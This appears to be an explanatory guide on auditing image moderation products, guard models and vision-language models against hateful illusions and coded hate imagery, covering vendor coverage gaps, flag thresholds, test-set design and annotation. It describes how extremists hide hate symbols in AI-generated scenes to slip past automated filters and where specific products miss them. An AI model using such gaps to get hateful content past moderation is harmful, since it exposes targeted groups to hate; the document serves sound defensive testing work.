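# Testing image moderation classifiers on hateful images that hide their message

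## How image moderation works and how images hide hate

Image moderation means finding pictures that break an online platform's rules and removing or restricting them. Most large platforms forbid hateful images, which attack or demean a particular group of people. Users report some of these images, but human moderators can look at only a fraction of what people upload. *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) describes how the volume of AI-generated material pushes platforms towards automatic detection. Developers designed most detection systems for images that show a hateful word or symbol openly. Since 2023, extremists have also spread images that hide the word or symbol inside an ordinary scene. There is little research, all of it recent, on whether moderation systems catch these images.

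### Four kinds of system

One well-known picture shows well-dressed people walking through a busy city street at night. From a distance, or at thumbnail size, their clothing forms the word "OBEY". *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to introduce a study of how moderation systems handle such pictures. The picture is harmless, and a platform would normally want to publish it. How the platform processes the upload and reaches a decision depends on which of four kinds of moderation system it runs.

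A moderation classifier takes only an image as input. Its makers decided what counts as "unsafe" when they built it, so the operator doesn't supply a question or a rule. The classifier gives the street scene a score from 0 to 1, say 0.12, where a higher score means the image is more likely to be unsafe. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any image that scores at or above it. If the threshold is 0.5, the street scene isn't flagged. Two classifiers that anyone can download are Q16, which researchers have used to look for unsafe images in large AI training datasets, and the safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

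A moderation API does the same job, but as an online service. The platform sends the picture to a company's servers and receives an answer, but cannot see the model that produced it. Commercial services usually rate several categories of harm separately. Qu and colleagues describe one that rates the likelihood of hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence in words, on a scale up to "very likely". It might rate the street scene "very unlikely" in all four categories. Users of the service must still decide which ratings count as a flag, and Qu and colleagues set the threshold at "possible".

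With a guard model, the operator also supplies a written rule. Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), that is, by training it further on the narrower task of judging content against a policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a current example. The operator writes the rule as a question, for instance whether the image promotes hatred of an ethnic group, and the software joins the question to an instruction and the picture. The model then computes how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" as its answer. If those strengths are *a* for "yes" and *b* for "no", the score is

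score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Strengths of 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no" would give the street scene a score of 0.12, and a threshold turns that into a decision as before. Because the rule is an input, one image can pass under one policy and fail under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that permits sexual content: the guard model passes a sexual image and blocks images that are unsafe in other ways.

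A general VLM takes images and text and answers in text. People use it for many things besides moderation, so the tester has to ask it whether an image is harmful. In their simplest prompt, Qu and colleagues asked whether the image contained hateful, offensive or inappropriate content and requested only a yes or no. A "no" would let the street scene through. A reply in words has no score to set a threshold on, and the wording of the question can change the answer. The models they tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2, both since superseded. Some of the models occasionally gave long, loosely structured replies, which the researchers then had to sort into right and wrong.

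### Vision encoders

A model's vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that carry some of the picture's meaning. A common design, the vision transformer, does this by cutting the picture into small square patches and computing how they relate to one another. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The rest of the model uses only the embeddings to produce a score or a sentence about the picture, so it cannot recover anything the encoder has dropped.

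The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They gathered 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for pictures and one for text. At each step, the encoders process a batch of pictures and their captions. Training adjusts the encoders to move each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Closeness is measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further examples. To decide whether a picture shows a street or a forest, one compares its embedding with those of the phrases "a street" and "a forest"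 and chooses the closer phrase.

This made CLIP a convenient base for other software. According to Qu and colleagues, Q16, the Stable Diffusion safety checker and the open VLM families LLaVA and CogVLM all use CLIP's vision encoder. A moderation classifier and a general model can therefore share a weakness even when different teams built them for different purposes.

### Hidden shapes and coded messages

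A viewer of an illusion such as the street scene has to see the shape before interpreting it. Qu and colleagues use the term "surface scene" for the harmless content that a viewer notices first. In a hateful illusion, the large-scale pattern of an AI-generated surface scene forms a hateful word or symbol. People see some of these patterns at once, but see others only when they step back, shrink the image or get a hint.

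The technique also has uses unrelated to hate. In September 2023, a user called Ugleh posted an AI-generated medieval village whose layout forms a spiral. According to TechSpot's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise*, a follow-up based on squares got almost 7 million views on X. People have used the same method to hide chequerboards and working QR codes.

Other concealed images show everything in plain view, but viewers miss the hate because they don't know the code. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), a study by a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism on social media, gives the example of "6 million pizzas", a phrase that mocks the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Someone who doesn't know the reference would see a video of pizza cooks discussing how long such an order would take as a video about pizza. A whole style can also serve as code.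 VOX-Pol's *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok* describes a trend built around Agartha, a mythical utopia inside a hollow Earth, in which energy drinks and pop songs mix with white supremacist themes. Most viewers will recognise the drink and the song, but far fewer will know what Agartha stands for.

A meme's meaning may depend on the combination of picture and caption. A photograph of an empty stadium is harmless, and so is the caption "our biggest fans", but together they mock a team. Hateful memes attack people in the same way. Facebook's AI researchers built a collection of more than 10,000 memes around such combinations for a public contest, the Hateful Memes Challenge, which Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) summarise in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*. Hateful memes of this kind are still difficult for guard models. *SingGuard* (2026), which tested several guard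 models on the pixels alone, explains that a system must combine the words in the picture with the scene around them and with knowledge about the group under attack.

An auditor has reason to test hidden shapes and coded messages separately, because failures on them need different fixes. A system that cannot make out a hidden word needs better vision, while one that misses the pizza reference needs knowledge, which has to be updated as codes change. Many hateful illusions require both vision and knowledge to detect. They often hide the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature, and Antisemitism Policy Trust's *Detecting Deepfakes* points out that viewers who already know the figure find it much more easily.

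### Documented use by extremists

Extremists began using the technique at about the time the villages went viral. *Propaganda for Fun*, an article by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that works against antisemitism, traces the campaign to threads from around September 2023 on 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. Posters urged others to make AI-generated propaganda and shared guides, some with advice on hiding offensive content. Much of the early propaganda was overt, such as the images Cauberghs found of cartoon characters in scenes of terrorism and genocide. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October, forum users produced many antisemitic images, and over the following weeks they began to use illusions. By mid-November Cauberghs had found Nazi symbols, portraits of Hitler and antisemitic slogans hidden in innocuous scenes, which users shared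 as a kind of inside joke.

The images soon appeared on other platforms, and ADL collected examples from X, Telegram, Gab and TikTok. It cautions that not every such image originated with the 4chan campaign.

In early 2024 illusions also appeared in offline propaganda. On 20 April, Hitler's birthday, the Michigan chapter of the white supremacist group White Lives Matter rented three roadside billboards in the Detroit area. One showed an apparently AI-generated mountain range with an image of Hitler in it. The company that sold the space apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". ADL said offline use was not yet widespread at that point.

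Nobody appears to have measured how common hateful illusions are. The nearest thing to a count comes from the Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity, and its partners, who searched Google in May 2024 for AI-generated and doctored images connected with Jews, Israel and Gaza. Of the 50 images and one video they gathered, 12 used hidden visual patterns. That proportion, nearly a quarter, cannot show how common such images are on a platform, because the set was small, the researchers assembled it partly by searching for antisemitic stereotypes, and human reviewers judged only 28 of the 51 items antisemitic.

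Two studies of extremist channels did not count images with hidden content separately, so they don't show how common such images are. Gaba and De Cristofaro classified 66 AI-generated images posted in 4chan threads and on a related X account from April to July 2024. They classed 28.8% as antisemitic and 9.1% as containing Nazi imagery. Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, examined 850 posts about or made with generative AI from 38 white supremacist Telegram channels, up to April 2024. AI-generated propaganda images were the most common tactic, with 222 instances. The Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian charity, recalls in *Generative Hate* that hidden words in images "became common in late 2023", but gives no figure to support this impression.

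The most recent evidence is CyberWell's set of 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026, grouped mainly by narrative, such as greed or mockery of the Holocaust. Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts, and those still online typically relied on coded language, humour or stereotype. Coded hate is evidently still a problem on the large platforms, but weak detection may not be the only reason it stays online, since platforms also enforce their rules on violent content more strictly. The data are much less informative about hidden shapes, because CyberWell's analysts found posts through keywords, detection software and manual review, and an illusion with an innocent caption could easily escape all three.

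### Hit rates, false alarms and thresholds

An audit can measure how a system handles concealed images, but it cannot estimate how many reach users without a figure for how often they appear. As an invented example, suppose an auditor gives a moderation classifier 100 images, 20 hateful and 80 harmless, and counts the flags at two different thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
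| Hateful images flagged (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Harmless images flagged (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of hateful images that the system flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. When the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the system flags four more hateful images and 16 more harmless ones.

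Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless images that the system correctly passes. At the threshold of 0.5, that is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, as does flagging everything or nothing. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is less useful when harmless images outnumber hateful ones, because a system that passed all 100 images would score 80% without catching anything. But balanced accuracy is the same at both thresholds in the table, so it doesn't reflect the difference between blocking a tenth of harmless images and blocking almost a third, which a platform would certainly notice.

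Published studies do not use these terms uniformly. Qu and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the hit rate, the share of hateful images flagged. Papers on guard models, including *Shieldstral* and *SingGuard*, report F1, which combines the hit rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. In the invented example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.53 when the auditor lowers the threshold.

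The choice of harmless images can change the result as much as the choice of measure. If all 80 harmless images were ordinary photographs, a system that flagged every illusion, including harmless ones like the spiral villages, would show a perfect hit rate on hateful illusions and no false alarms. To detect this flaw, the auditor needs controls made in the same way as the hateful images but without a hateful message, such as the "OBEY" street scene.

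## Checking what each product claims to detect

Before sending any test images, the auditor reads each product's documentation and records whether it covers hate in images, which kinds of hate, what outputs it returns, and which outputs will count as a flag. The auditor also records the version and date, since vendors change their models and documentation. Without this step, an auditor could send hateful images to a service that checks only for nudity and violence, get a detection rate near zero, and wrongly conclude that the service cannot recognize hidden messages.

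### Products with no hate category for images

OpenAI's free moderation API accepts text and images, but it doesn't check images for hate. It returns scores for 13 categories, including "hate" and "hate/threatening". In its API guide, as of November 2026, OpenAI marks both as text only and warns that a request containing only an image gets a score of 0 for them. Only six categories apply to images, and they cover violence, self-harm and sexual content.

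The model has had this limit since its launch. OpenAI listed the same six categories in its launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), and said it was working on image support for more. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still listed hate as text only, and its accuracy figures are for text.

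OpenAI's *Moderation* guide (August 2026 copy) includes a complete sample response for a frame from a war film. The violence score is 0.86 and the overall flag is "true". The hate score is about 0.0000003, not quite the promised 0. From that number alone, an auditor could not tell whether the model had found no hate or had never checked. Another field lists the types of input behind each score, and it is empty for hate, which shows that the model had not checked. The sample also shows why the overall flag is weak evidence of hate detection, because a picture of Nazi soldiers shooting civilians could set it off through the violence category alone.

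SafeSearch, part of Google's Cloud Vision service, has no hate category. According to a September 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, it rates how likely an image is to fall into each of five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. The possible ratings are "very unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely", "very likely" and "unknown".

### Microsoft and Amazon

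Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's current moderation service, covers hate in images. Its image model rates each picture's hate severity as 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) or 6 (high). A Microsoft page last updated on 21 November 2025 gives "Antisemitic imagery" as an example of high severity, so the Happy Merchant caricature falls within the stated coverage. Imagery promoting eugenics is an example of medium severity. The examples of low severity include pictures from the "No Hate Speech" movement, because that level also covers positive sentiment about identity groups.

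Customers can use the service through an image API or a multimodal API, which takes text together with the image. In a November 2024 copy of its *Transparency Note*, Microsoft explains that the multimodal API also examines words extracted from the image by optical character recognition (OCR). It describes no such step for the image API, so an auditor testing slurs should try both. Microsoft also warns in the note that the service might miss content in images that are "not clearly discernible" or that someone has edited, and a hateful illusion could easily fit that description.

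Input limits belong in the notes too. Microsoft's *QuickStart*, in a copy from February 2026, lists the image API's version as 2024-09-01 and the maximum file size as 4 MB. The service analyses only the first frame of an animated file, so it misses any symbol that appears only in later frames.

Amazon Rekognition, one of two relevant products sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), is an image analysis service that labels pictures. A July 2026 copy of AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists a top-level label "Hate Symbols", with "Nazi Party", "White Supremacy" and "Extremist" beneath it. These labels describe symbols and movements, and none is for written slurs. A product can also change without its users choosing to update. On the same page, AWS told video customers still on version 6.1 that it would move them to version 7 automatically from May 2024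 unless they asked for an extension.

Each Rekognition label comes with a confidence from 0 to 100. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, the service leaves out any label below 50 unless the customer sets a different minimum. An empty response might therefore mean a confidence of 49 or of 0. An auditor who wants to compare thresholds has to lower the minimum before sending the images, because getting the missing scores later means paying for the queries again.

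Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is designed to filter the inputs and outputs of AI models, but customers can also send it images without involving a model. AWS made its image filters generally available in March 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). In a July 2026 copy of AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the hate category explicitly includes hate group symbols. Image filtering is off by default, so an auditor who forgets to turn it on will record misses that have nothing to do with the classifier. The filter also evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, which could spoil a test that uses longer text.

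### Specialist vendors

Hive and Sightengine, two companies that specialise in content detection, define their coverage much more narrowly and precisely. Hive's classifier is made up of many small classifiers, called heads, each of which checks for one thing, such as Nazi symbols. Hive's *Visual Moderation* (January 2026) describes what each hate class covers. The Nazi class covers Nazi-style swastikas, SS insignia, identifiable uniforms and depictions of Hitler. The Ku Klux Klan class covers robes, pointed hoods and burning crosses. Drawings count the same as photographs.

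Hive's Nazi class explicitly excludes images with the words "Nazi" or "Hitler" but no accompanying symbol, and its Klan class excludes the letters "KKK" alone. So Hive's visual hate classes cover symbols but not slurs. The Confederate class allows more variation in form, including obscured flags and edited versions in which the flag is clearly a component. That wording arguably covers a Confederate flag formed by the fields and roads of a landscape.

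Hive reports on its website that its visual hate models have a typical hit rate above 98% and a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they can apply only to the classes as Hive defines them. A slur spelled out by the trees in a forest belongs to none of those classes, so the figures don't measure how well the models detect such an image.

Sightengine's offensive-2.0 model returns separate scores for Nazi, supremacist, Confederate and terrorist imagery. Sightengine's *Hate & Offensive Content Detection* (copy from August 2026) lists more symbols than Hive's catalogue, including the Celtic cross, the SS bolts and several runes. The model has a separate class for swastikas in Hindu, Buddhist and other religious settings, which keeps temple photographs out of the Nazi class, but it has no class for slurs.

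Even a long list of classes can leave out much of a test set. Qu and colleagues hid 23 slurs and slogans and 18 kinds of symbol in their images. Judging by Sightengine's descriptions, its classes clearly cover seven of the 18 symbols: the swastika, the Iron Cross, the SS bolts, the Confederate flag, Hitler, the Celtic cross and the Klan's blood drop cross. They don't clearly cover the Happy Merchant or the misogynist, anti-Muslim and anti-LGBTQ symbols. A single hit rate for Sightengine on the whole set would therefore combine images its classes clearly cover with images they may not.

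### Open models

Q16 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker have no separate hate category, though both flag some openly hateful images. Qu and colleagues explain that Q16 was trained on pictures with morally negative and morally positive content. This makes its flags hard to interpret. If Q16 flags an illusion whose surface scene is a bombed-out building, the ruins may have triggered the flag instead of the hidden message. Only testing it on an illusion of the same building with a harmless hidden message can help to tell which.

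For guard models such as LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2, the auditor has to record the model, the categories of harm it was trained on and, separately, the written policy used in the test. The trained categories may or may not include hate in images. An operator can often write a new rule against hate, but that doesn't guarantee that the model learned to recognise hate. Open models make record-keeping easier because an auditor can save the exact file and run it again years later, whereas a company can replace the model behind an API at any time. OpenAI tells customers to expect such changes and says that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration.

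The table summarises the notes for the products with fixed categories. Its flag rules are starting points for an auditor, and some follow the vendors' own defaults.

| Product | Hate in images | Output | Starting flag rule | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | No, text only | Score from 0 to 1 per category, plus an overall flag | None for hate; report the overall flag separately | OpenAI, November 2026 |
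| Google SafeSearch | No | Likelihood word for each of five categories | None for hate | Google Cloud, September 2026 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, image API | Yes | Severity 0, 2, 4 or 6 | Hate severity of 4 or more | Microsoft, November 2025 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, multimodal API | Yes, including text in the image | Severity from 0 to 7 | Hate severity of 4 or more | Microsoft, November 2025; Microsoft, November 2024 |
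| Amazon Rekognition, version 7 | Hate symbols | Confidence from 0 to 100 per label | "Hate Symbols" at 50 or more | AWS, July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes, including hate-group symbols | Blocked or passed at a chosen filter strength | Blocked for hate | AWS, July 2026 |
| Hive Visual Moderation | Listed symbols, not words alone | Score from 0 to 1 per class | Any hate-symbol class at 0.9 or more | Hive, January 2026 |
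| Sightengine offensive-2.0 | Listed symbols | Score from 0 to 1 per class | Any hate-symbol class at 0.5 or more | Sightengine, August 2026 |
| Q16 | No separate category | Overall score for "unsafe" | Overall result of "unsafe" | Qu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | No separate category | Overall score for "unsafe" | Overall result of "unsafe" | Qu and colleagues, July 2025 |

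### Writing a flag rule

If a product returns probabilities, the flag rule is a threshold on a named class, such as "flag the image if the Nazi score is at least 0.9". Hive's *Visual Moderation* recommends 0.9 as a starting point and advises customers to adjust it using their own data. If a product returns likelihood words, the rule flags any image rated "possible", "likely" or "very likely". Removing "possible" from that list works like raising a threshold.

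For severity levels, the rule names the lowest level that counts. Suppose an auditor sends 40 hateful and 40 harmless images to a service that uses Azure's four levels, and gets these invented results:

| Severity returned | Hateful images (of 40) | Harmless images (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |

If a severity of 2 or higher counts as a flag, the hit rate is 26/40, or 0.65, and the false-alarm rate is 0.25. With a threshold of 4, the rates are 0.40 and 0.05, and with a threshold of 6, they are 0.15 and 0. The service's ratings are the same in all three cases, but one auditor could report that it catches 65% of hateful images and another that it misses 85% of them. For Azure, a threshold of 2 would also flag pictures from the "No Hate Speech" movement that the model had rated correctly under Microsoft's definitions.

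It is hard to set equivalent thresholds across products because their scales measure different things. A probability or a likelihood word expresses the model's confidence that something is present, while Azure's severity expresses how serious the consequences of showing the image would be. A model might detect a mild stereotype with complete confidence and still return a severity of 2. The word "high" also differs between products. In Azure it describes the worst content, so a rule that flags only "high" lets the most through, whereas in Bedrock it is the strongest filter setting and blocks the most.

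One way round this is to adjust every product until it flags the same share of harmless images, then compare hit rates. This works less well for products with coarse scales. The service in the example can run at a false-alarm rate of 0.25, 0.05 or 0, but not 0.10. It is safer to choose one main rule for each product before seeing any results, and to publish the results at the other settings alongside those for the main rule. The vendor's default is the preferable choice because many customers will not change it.

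The rule must also specify which categories count. Qu and colleagues used the hate category where they considered a product to have one, and the overall "unsafe" result for OpenAI's model, Q16 and the safety checker. This favors the products without a hate category, because a flag for violence or nudity counts as a detection. Sightengine has separate classes for Nazi and religious swastikas, and a hidden Nazi swastika may score highly only in the religious class. A platform that blocks the Nazi class would let that image through, so the auditor should count it as a miss, but also record the score because it shows that the model detected the shape.

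### Missing coverage and missed detection

Failing to flag a hateful image is a detection failure only if the product is meant to detect such images. OpenAI's model isn't, so a hate score near 0 for a swastika is consistent with its documentation. Microsoft does offer Azure's image API for this purpose, so a score of 0 for an antisemitic caricature is a detection failure.

A hateful image can stay online because the product doesn't claim to detect hate in images, or because it does but misses that one. A buyer can find missing coverage in the documentation before paying for a query, and can fill the gap with another product. If a slur is written openly in the picture, the buyer could also extract the words with OCR and send them to OpenAI's model, whose hate category covers text but not images. Missed detections show up only in testing, and the vendor usually has to fix them.

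Coverage can also differ between images in the same test. Hive claims to detect swastikas but not slurs, so passing an illusion counts as a missed detection only if the hidden message is a swastika. The auditor should therefore record coverage for each kind of message and calculate the hit rate for covered messages separately from the rest. A vendor's warning about difficult images doesn't change what is covered. Microsoft's caution about unclear or edited images makes a miss on an illusion less surprising, but the service still claims to detect hate in images.

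An auditor cannot tell from documentation alone whether a product missed an image because its message was hidden. The auditor also needs the product's results on images that show the same words and symbols openly. In Qu and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's model flagged only one of 23 images that openly showed a slur or slogan and one of 39 that openly showed a symbol, so its near-total failure on illusions is very weak evidence that hiding the message caused the misses.

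The audit tested six moderation classifiers. OpenAI's did not cover hate in images, and Google's has no hate category in its current documentation. Q16 and the safety checker return only a general "unsafe" result. The other two are Microsoft services. The multimodal API is part of Azure AI Content Safety and clearly covers hate, so its misses are detection failures. It is less certain which product the other service is.

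### Which Microsoft service the 2025 audit called

Qu and colleagues call one classifier Microsoft's Image Moderation API and cite a page about Azure Content Moderator, an older service, but the output they describe doesn't match that service. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the older and newer services differ, and Google's documentation provides the remaining information.

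| | Categories | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues' description | Hate, self-harm, sexual, violence | "Unknown", then "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Azure Content Moderator | Content types such as adult or profanity | Yes or no for each type |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, self-harm, sexual, violence | Severity levels |
| Google SafeSearch | Adult, spoof, medical, violence, racy | "Unknown", then "very unlikely" to "very likely" |

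The description links to Content Moderator but uses the categories of Content Safety and the scale of SafeSearch, so no single product matches all of it. The most likely explanation is that Qu and colleagues called Content Safety's image API, cited the wrong page and carried over the likelihood words from SafeSearch, which they were testing at the same time. They report counting only the "Hate" category, which Microsoft's comparison lists under Content Safety. They also used Content Safety's multimodal API, so they already had access to the service. The main evidence for Content Moderator is the citation, which is specific enough to name the API. They have published their code, which may show the address they sent their requests to.

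The service flagged none of the 23 explicit slurs and slogans, five of the 39 explicit symbols and almost none of the illusions. If it was Content Moderator, which Microsoft now advises customers to leave for Content Safety, the figures are probably low because the product didn't cover this kind of content. If it was Content Safety, they are detection failures, and the weak results on explicit symbols would worry a buyer as much as those on illusions. Even then, the rule for flagging an image would be unclear. Content Safety rates images 0, 2, 4 or 6, and none of these ratings corresponds to "possible", so a reader cannot tell whether an image rated 2 counted as flagged.

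## Building the test images

To measure the effect of concealment, an auditor needs two images of each hateful message, one that shows it openly and one that hides it in a scene. If the auditor compared open swastikas with hidden slurs, a lower detection rate for the hidden images might only mean that the classifier is worse at detecting slurs.

### What each version of an image rules out

The auditor also needs harmless controls, because a classifier can flag an image just for its surface scene or for the slightly odd look of many illusions. In the following invented example, an auditor pairs each of 40 hateful messages with its own scene and sends five versions of every scene to a moderation classifier.

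| Version of the scene | Flagged (of 40) | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful message in full view, for example on a banner | 30 | Whether the classifier recognises the message at all |
| Hateful message hidden | 10 | Whether it still does so under concealment |
| Similar harmless shape in full view | 4 | Whether any bold shape or lettering triggers a flag |
| Similar harmless shape hidden | 6 | Whether the look of an illusion triggers a flag |
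| Nothing added | 5 | Whether the scene triggers a flag |

The hit rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25 when the messages are hidden, and even 0.25 overstates how well the classifier detects them. The classifier also flagged six harmless illusions, so only about four of its ten hits on hidden messages can be attributed to the messages themselves. Subtracting false alarms in the same way for messages in full view leaves 26 of 30 hits. An auditor who had only the top two rows would have reported that the classifier still catches a quarter of hidden hate.

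The auditor can also compare the classifier's results on the visible and hidden versions of each message. Suppose that the classifier also flagged eight of the ten detected hidden messages in full view. Concealment then caused it to miss 22 of the 30 messages it could recognise. The auditor can't learn anything about concealment from the ten messages the classifier missed in full view, and the scene probably triggered the two hits among their hidden versions.

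An audit of a different kind of concealed hate shows why it matters to test the open version too. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on racist scenes in which cats, pigs and other non-human characters replace people. The researchers first showed seven detectors 30 hateful images with the people still in them. OpenAI's moderation API and Amazon Rekognition flagged none, so they left both out of the main test. Without this step, a near-zero score on the animal images could have been wrongly attributed to the animals.

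Versions between the two extremes can help narrow down the cause. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested VLMs on harmful words in several forms, including these three: black text on a white background, objects such as seashells that spell the word in full view, and words hidden in the arrangement of a whole scene. GPT-4o read all of the plain words, 90.6% of the words made of objects and 0.3% of those hidden in a scene. Unusual lettering therefore explains little of the drop between plain and hidden words.

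### The HatefulIllusion dataset

Qu and colleagues built the HatefulIllusion dataset for their 2025 audit. It contains 62 hateful messages, of which 23 are slurs or slogans and 39 are pictures of symbols. The researchers asked a small language model for the most popular slurs and the most notorious hate symbols. They then added five longer antisemitic and anti-Muslim phrases from an earlier study and searched online for two or three pictures of each symbol. Because the list is largely based on a language model's output, it may differ from what moderators commonly see on a particular platform.

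The researchers used GPT-4o to come up with 30 surface scenes, such as a forest and a desert. They then used an image generator to combine every message with every scene, which gave 1,860 images. All the images came from the same generator, so a hit rate on this set may not hold for illusions made with other tools.

Annotators judged that 1,571 of the images, or 84.5%, carried the intended message, and they sorted those images by how easily they could see the message.

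| Visibility | Slurs and slogans | Symbols | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily visible | 248 | 783 | 1,031 |
| Faint | 356 | 184 | 540 |
| Not readable | 86 | 203 | 289 |
| Total | 690 | 1,170 | 1,860 |

Faint images make up 59% of the readable slurs and slogans but only 19% of the readable symbols. A system could therefore score better on symbols overall just because fewer of them are faint. Comparisons between the two kinds of message should use images with the same level of visibility.

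The 1,571 images also provide less information than 1,571 independent images would, because they share 62 messages and 30 scenes. A system that doesn't recognise a particular slur will probably miss it in every scene, so one gap can cause up to 30 misses. Chu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own set, whose 4,370 hateful images come from 65 source scenes. To get a realistic margin of error, an auditor can draw whole messages at random, with repeats allowed, keep all the images of each message drawn, and recalculate the hit rate. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the hit rate depends on which messages are in the set.

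### Annotation and agreement

Three members of the research team labelled every image independently, in two rounds. In the first round, they looked at the original image and reported whether they could immediately see any message from the project's list. Images in which they could are labelled easily visible. For the rest, the annotators looked at altered versions that imitate the view from a distance. An image is labelled faint if they could see a message in any of these versions, and not readable if they couldn't. The majority decided each label.

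Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.783 for these labels. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Three annotators form three pairs. If all three give an image the same label, all three pairs agree, and if one annotator dissents, only one pair agrees. The average share of agreeing pairs over all images is the observed agreement, *P*o. The agreement expected by chance, *P*e, is the sum of the squared shares of each label. Then

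kappa = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the annotators used the three levels of visibility about as often as they appear in the final labels (55%, 29% and 16%), chance agreement would be about 0.42. A kappa of 0.783 would then mean that a pair of annotators agreed on roughly 87% of images.

Researchers usually call values between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial agreement. Agreement was higher for slurs and slogans (0.860) than for symbols (0.725), perhaps because it is easier to agree on whether letters spell a word than on whether a shape is a particular symbol.

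Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement score. In the study by Chu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 96.0% of images, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa, was only 0.562. The annotators had called about 95% of the images hateful, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 91% of the time.

Kappa doesn't measure whether other people would label the images the same way. All three annotators knew which messages might be in the images, and they encountered each message up to 30 times. Their agreement is good evidence that the messages are there, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary user would notice them.

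### The explicit images

HatefulIllusion's explicit images are the pictures of the 62 messages themselves. Qu and colleagues started with 70 candidates, asked GPT-4o whether each one showed hateful or sensitive content, and dropped the eight that it did not classify as hateful (two verbal messages and six symbols). When they later tested GPT-4o on the remaining 62, it flagged every one.

GPT-4o's perfect score is largely a result of the filtering, because the researchers had already removed the images on which it was likely to fail. Before the filter, it would have scored 23 of 25 (92%) on verbal messages and 39 of 45 (87%) on symbols, close to the 87% and 90% that the two Gemini models reached on the filtered set. The comparison is rough, since the question differed and some of the removed images may have been harmless, but it gives no reason to rank GPT-4o above Gemini on explicit images.

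The filter is less of a problem for the comparison between open and hidden messages. GPT-4o flagged all 62 messages when they were shown openly, so when it misses one hidden in an illusion, the reason cannot be that it doesn't recognise the message as hateful.

Li and colleagues filtered their test posts separately for each model. They kept a post only if the model, given text alone, judged the complete sentence harmful and the same sentence without its key word harmless. This applies the same rule to every model and works well for measuring how much each model's performance drops, but it is less suited to ranking models because each one is tested on its own set of posts.

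In an audit that compares products, people should choose the messages using a written definition of hate, before any tested system processes them. People from the targeted groups can catch symbols that a general list leaves out. If the selectors disagree about a message, the auditor can keep it in a separate group instead of deleting it.

Another weakness is that there are too few explicit images. A system that flags 16 of the 23 open slurs and slogans has a hit rate of 0.70, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 0.49 to 0.84. The 39 symbol pictures don't give a much more precise estimate, because many of the symbols appear two or three times across the set.

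The explicit images also lack the illusions' surface scenes, so the two groups differ in more than concealment. A classifier might recognise a swastika that fills the picture but miss one shown openly on a flag in a crowded street. Placing each message openly in the same scenes as its hidden versions, as a banner, a poster or graffiti, would remove this difference. With 62 messages and 30 scenes, this would give every illusion an open counterpart and enlarge the explicit group from 62 images to 1,860.

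### Harmless controls

The harmless illusions in HatefulIllusion hide the digits 0 to 9. Qu and colleagues tested their systems on 260 of them and found few false alarms. Digit illusions are a fair test of whether a system flags illusions in general, but a poor test of whether it can tell a hateful shape from a similar harmless one, because digits don't resemble hateful images such as the Happy Merchant.

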